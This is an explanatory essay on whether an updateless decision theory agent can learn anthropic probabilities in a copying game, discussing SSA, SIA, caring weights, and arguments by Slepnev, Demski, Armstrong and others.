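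Critch calls the hidden coin "merely a fiction" because it ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about which goals are right. But he suggests that a person who acted on such a mixture might experience the shift from one goal to another as "finding an answer" to a moral question.

### A selfish agent

Slepnev also used the result to say what selfishness could mean for an agent that expects to be copied. He suggested giving the agent a prior over different kinds of selfishness and then letting it learn. He called this a "robustly selfish agent".

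In Slepnev's terms, an SSA-selfish person cares about their own future and uses SSA to work out which future to expect. An SIA-selfish person does the same with SIA. After three rounds with N = 10, the copies whose histories contain more "not copied" than "copied" have a total SSA probability of about 98%, and they bet as SSA recommends. Under SIA, about 98% of the probability falls on copies that bet as SIA recommends. So under either rule, nearly all the probability falls on copies that have become selfish in that rule's sense, although the agent began with no commitment to the rule.

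The prior can include other views of personal identity. One commenter on *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* objected that if you are asked to bet before the event, you know you won't be one of the new clones. The commenter argued that the game must be assuming that a person is a psychology and not a particular body. Slepnev replied that his approach was agnostic about this. An agent could give a third of its concern to SSA, a third to SIA and a third to physical continuity, the view that only the original body is you.

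Suppose the copies can tell which of them has the original body, and that one round has just produced 100 people. Under physical continuity, this outcome had a probability of 1/11, all of it assigned to being the original. Its probability was also 1/11 under SSA and 10/11 under SIA, but in both cases it was divided evenly among the 100 people. For the original, the odds between physical continuity, SSA and SIA are now 100:1:10, so the original bets against another copying at about 5:1. For each of the 99 clones, physical continuity is ruled out and the odds favor SIA over SSA by 10:1, so the clones bet on another copying at 101:20, even though they remember the same results as the original.

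## Does the agent learn a fact or follow a preference?

Slepnev's agent bets as if it were gradually discovering which rule is true, but its preferences don't change from the first round to the last. Readers of *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* disagreed about whether to call this learning. The answer depends largely on where the caring weights come from.

### Weights that imitate any updating

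One commenter couldn't decide whether the result was deep. The bets follow from weights that Slepnev chose. The commenter suspected that, with other weights, an agent could imitate any pattern of updating, including patterns no rational learner would show. Slepnev asked for an example.

The commenter proposed ten coin tosses. Each toss creates copies of the agent only if it lands tails, and everyone soon learns the results. The agent can place any value on money that its copies receive at each point. Suppose it cares a lot about a dollar that arrives just after heads, tails, heads (HTH), and much less about a dollar that arrives one toss later, whichever way that toss lands. The commenter said this would seem to violate "conservation of expected evidence", the requirement that your confidence today should equal the average confidence you expect to have tomorrow.

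Here is an example of the breach, with made-up numbers. Suppose a dollar is worth 4 to the agent if it arrives at HTH, 1 if it arrives at HTT, and ½ if it arrives at any of the four histories that are one toss longer. After HT, someone offers the agent tickets on the third toss. If the tickets pay out at once, the agent bets on heads at 4:1. If they pay out after the fourth toss, it bets at even odds, because each side of the bet now reaches two histories worth ½ each. If these odds were beliefs, the agent would be both 80% and 50% sure of heads on the same toss. The agent can consistently accept both odds because it puts a high value on getting money right after the third toss if that toss is heads.

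An agent's bets match a Bayesian's only if the weight of each history equals the total weight of its continuations. SSA and SIA both meet this condition in the copying game. With N = 10, SSA gives "copied" a weight of 1/11 and its two continuations weights of 1/121 and 10/121, which add up to 1/11. SIA gives "copied" a weight of 10/11 and its two continuations weights of 100/121 and 10/121, which add up to 10/11. Any fixed mixture of the two rules also meets the condition.

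SIA passes because each player has the same average number of successors, 1/11 × 100 + 10/11 × 1 = 10, regardless of earlier rounds. If the game offered further copying only to people who had already been copied, their branch would gain SIA weight in later rounds, and the sums would no longer match.

UDT doesn't impose the condition, but Slepnev's agent meets it because the agent values its copies only at the end of the game. The weight of an earlier history is therefore the sum of the weights of the final histories that descend from it. Such an agent has to bet as a Bayesian with some prior would.

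This rules out the incoherent cases but leaves many odd, coherent ones. Take a two-round game in which the agent gives a weight of 0.45 to each history with exactly one copying, and 0.05 to each of the other two. After being copied once, the agent will bet 9:1 against being copied again. It also seems to learn from experience, but it acts as if copying tends to alternate with not copying. UDT allows these weights just as it allows Slepnev's. The commenter is therefore right that UDT doesn't favour SSA or SIA, both of which Slepnev built into the game, over other ways of weighting copies.

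### Each rule's believers expect to be proved right

Under either rule, players whose memories favour that rule have about 98% of the weight after three rounds and about 99.9% after ten. Someone sure of either SIA or SSA therefore expects the game to confirm their rule. Afterwards, they can say that all but an unlucky few of the agent's copies learned the truth.

In the hidden-coin version, you could find out which rule was true by looking at the coin after the game. The copying game has no coin, and a list of everyone who had existed, what they remembered and how each event turned out would be the same whichever rule was true. Slepnev concedes in his post that UDT will seem to a believer in either rule to be learning that rule, but "from an agnostic perspective we can't tell what's being learned".

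Armstrong goes further than the agnostic. In a reply in *All of drnickbone's Comments + Replies*, he repeats his claim that different anthropic theories are "correct answers to different questions". He pairs SIA with the question of how many people like you each universe contains. If he is right, players with opposite histories don't disagree about a single fact, so the game could not have shown which of them was correct.

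Anyone who still thinks one rule is correct needs a reason that doesn't come from betting. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, tries to supply one. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected results, given that you choose it. Critics say people who combine EDT with SIA, or with most versions of SSA, can be led into a guaranteed loss.

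The post illustrates this with a pair of bets adapted from Briggs (2010). On Sunday, researchers offer Sleeping Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking, they offer her another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Sunday's bet has an expected value of $1.50. When she wakes, SIA puts tails at 2/3, and EDT tells her to count the $6 twice, since she will make the same choice at her other waking. She values the second bet at

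2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19 = 5/3,

or about $1.67. She accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands.

Critics conclude that Beauty shouldn't have updated on waking. The post answers that she can commit on Sunday to refusing the later bet. If she hasn't, she only has to ask on waking whether that bet is good given what she now believes. The loss also depends on her using EDT and caring about money won at her other waking. It would be strange for Beauty to change her confidence in tails because she had switched decision theories or become more selfish.

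The post then derives both rules from two questions. The first is which observer you are in a world that contains you. Without further information, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of its observers. The second is how likely you were to exist in that world. If you were bound to exist wherever conditions allowed it, the result is SSA with every observer in the reference class. If more observers gave you a better chance of existing, the result is SIA. The post slightly favors the SSA answer.

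This is a reasonable argument that anthropic beliefs can be correct or incorrect, but it doesn't show that Slepnev's agent acquires any. As the post notes, the choice of anthropic rule makes no difference to someone following an updateless version of EDT, because the prior determines the policy. In Slepnev's agent, the rules appear only as caring weights. A person who gave SSA and SIA equal credence could set the weights to match, and would then bet as if updating that credence. But they would have to decide that their concern for their copies should follow their beliefs, and UDT doesn't require that.

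### What the starting weights decide

Slepnev said his post's goal was "a crisp model of updating in favor of this or that anthropic assumption". If the agent gave a third of its concern to physical continuity, he expected people who believe in physical continuity to see UDT learning it too, with high probability.

Slepnev is right that updateless agents can learn anthropic probabilities, but only in a long game, and only if the copies can tell who has the original body. The agent needs rounds with copying to distinguish continuity from SSA, because a round without copying has a 10/11 chance under both. Under continuity, a ten-round game has a 39% chance of including no copying, and it takes 32 rounds to bring that chance below 5%.

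Once a clone has ruled out continuity, no later result can restore it. A believer in continuity won't mind this, because on that view the copies never deserved concern.

An agent also never learns a view that starts with no weight. Suppose an agent divides its concern equally between SSA and SIA, is copied in each of seven rounds, and finds itself in the original body every time. Under both rules, the chance of this is one in 100 trillion, yet the agent keeps betting as if continuity were impossible. If it had started with just a millionth of its concern on continuity, it would now favour continuity over SIA by about 20:1.

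Ordinary Bayesians face the same problem with hypotheses to which they give no prior probability, but they can say that the prior was a guess about the world. The weights in Slepnev's agent specify whom it cares about, and there is no agreed list of views that should get any weight. Slepnev acknowledged a similar gap in the discussion under *Complete Class*, where he wrote that the theory of merging two agents "sheds no light on choosing a and b", the weights on their two sets of goals.

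In the same discussion, Abram Demski, who wrote the post, used "nosy neighbors" for sets of values that apply even in worlds where other values are right.

Slepnev has since illustrated the case that causes no problem with an agent that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. In rainbow-world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because they are harder to make, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. The agent can observe which world it is in. If it gives the two worlds equal weight, making whatever is valuable in the world it observes is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so a UDT agent follows the evidence.

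Now suppose the rainbow values are nosy, meaning they also count rainbows in puppy-world as worth 100. In puppy-world, rainbows contribute ½ × 100 = 50 to the agent's total and puppies contribute ½ × 90 = 45, so the agent will make rainbows even when it can see that it is in puppy-world.

Demski thought nosiness might be self-limiting if caring about other worlds left less concern for one's own. If the rainbow values' 100 were split evenly between the two worlds, rainbows would contribute only 25 in puppy-world, and the agent would make puppies. SSA and SIA have fixed totals of this kind.

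Slepnev also doubted that nosy values were worth modelling. It seemed irrational to him, for example, to thank Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings and then add that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had called them unfeeling brutes. A commenter called Diffractor disagreed, saying that someone who contemplates a universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good might well hope that a cosmic ray would reverse the goals of an agent there. Diffractor has a point, since many people who condemn torture condemn it even where everyone approves of it. A method that works for SSA and SIA may therefore not work for moral views.

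In 2024 Demski described a broader problem in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. Suppose your prior gives a 50% chance that you live in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. You are actually on Earth, and you face a counterfactual mugging. If the lizards' reward is large enough, you will refuse to pay if you follow UDT, however obvious it is that there are no lizards. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, but a broad prior will contain many possibilities like the lizards.

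Someone could distort the copying game in the same way. In the two-round game with N = 10, players who were copied in the first round should bet on a second copying, because betting against it would cost the agent 81/242 of a dollar, or about 33 cents. But suppose a predictor pays 70 cents to every final copy whose first result was "not copied", provided that the players who *were* copied would bet against a second copying. Those final copies have half the total weight, so the payment is worth 35 cents to the agent, and the copied players will bet against what they seemed to have learned. Slepnev's result therefore requires that each bet affect only people who share the bettor's history.

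Demski's solution is to let the agent update on some questions. He imagines that we have narrowed the human prior to two candidates and that an AI could work out which is ours. If acting on a 50-50 mixture would be catastrophic by the standards of the right candidate, we would want the AI to drop the wrong one. He also suggests that hypotheses might bargain with one another, and that those that demand too much in other branches would get less influence, though he admits this idea is hand-wavy.

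If the two candidates were SSA and SIA, an agent of this kind would abandon one of them. But Demski's proposal assumes that one prior is correct in some sense beyond the agent's current preferences, and people who hold the preference view deny this about SSA and SIA.

### Could evidence decide?

One reader asked whether you could find out which rule is true, at least for yourself, by running the copying game. A commenter called Dacyn said yes, once you had uploaded your brain to a computer so that it could be copied. But if many people did this, most agents would end up believing SIA, while most descendants of most of the original players would believe SSA.

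Suppose 1,331 people each play three rounds with N = 10, all of a player's descendants share the same events, and the results come out exactly in proportion to the odds. The descendants of 1,300 of the original players remember mostly not being copied, so they favour SSA. The other 31 players have 1.3 million descendants, out of a final population of 1.331 million, who remember mostly being copied and favour SIA. SIA would get about 98% of the vote in a poll of individuals, but SSA would get about 98% if each original player's descendants shared one vote. You would already need a view about how to count copies to decide which poll to trust.

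The weighted-coin version of Sleeping Beauty doesn't require copying anyone. When the researchers tell you during a waking how the coin landed, you make the 10:1 update, and so does any friend you bring along.

Only one version of you walks out however the coin landed, so you lose the update at the end. SSA and SIA now agree that the unlikely side had a 1/11 chance. You can't build up evidence by repeating the experiment, because each update disappears before the next run begins.

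Slepnev wrote in his post that our current evidence might already strongly favour one rule, which would undermine the view, popular on LessWrong, that there is no unique answer. When a reader asked what evidence he meant, he said he had "just a vague hope". He thought it should be possible to find some, because many past events have affected the Earth's population, but he was still very confused about it.

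Suppose some event in prehistory had a 1/11 chance of making humanity 100 times more numerous, and it happened. To an agent that values people half by SSA and half by SIA, this would look like being copied in one round of the game, and would count 10:1 in favour of SIA. But nobody knows the odds of such events, and we would also have to include the population booms that could have happened but didn't, since each counts in favour of SSA.

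A more basic difficulty is that none of these events copied anyone. Armstrong has argued that when nobody has a duplicate, anthropic reasoning is ordinary Bayesian updating. In his example, you walk through the woods by one of two roads, one of which may have been tampered with. You set out at eight and emerge at noon. Anyone on the tampered road would discover the tampering at ten, whether it was a bomb, a roadblock or bright pink paint.

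At ten you would be alive on either road, and you would know whether yours was the tampered one. Ordinary updating applies then, and it works the same way in all three cases. If the tampered road has a bomb, a traveller there will die a moment later, but that can't change what you should believe if you are on the other road. Surviving is therefore the same sort of evidence as not seeing pink paint.

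Armstrong extends the argument back through earlier generations and then to the origin of life. For that last case, he imagines a recording machine in orbit that would have existed whether or not life began. In all these cases, ordinary updating gives the same answers as SIA. Getting SSA's answers requires a prior that divides each world's probability by its number of observers, which Armstrong considers strange.

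The orbiting machine is also a useful test of Slepnev's hope. It could have recorded the prehistoric event, which had a 1/11 chance of happening, and the recording would be the same whether SSA or SIA was true. If Armstrong is right, we can correctly update on that recording in only one way, and we can't use the Earth's population history to choose between SSA and SIA.

A defender of SSA can reply that Armstrong assumes too much, since the Doomsday argument puts all humans in one reference class even though no two are copies of each other. But the defender would need to justify that reference class before the population record could count as evidence for either rule. Armstrong's argument doesn't cover exact copies who can't tell which copy they are, and human history has no examples of those.
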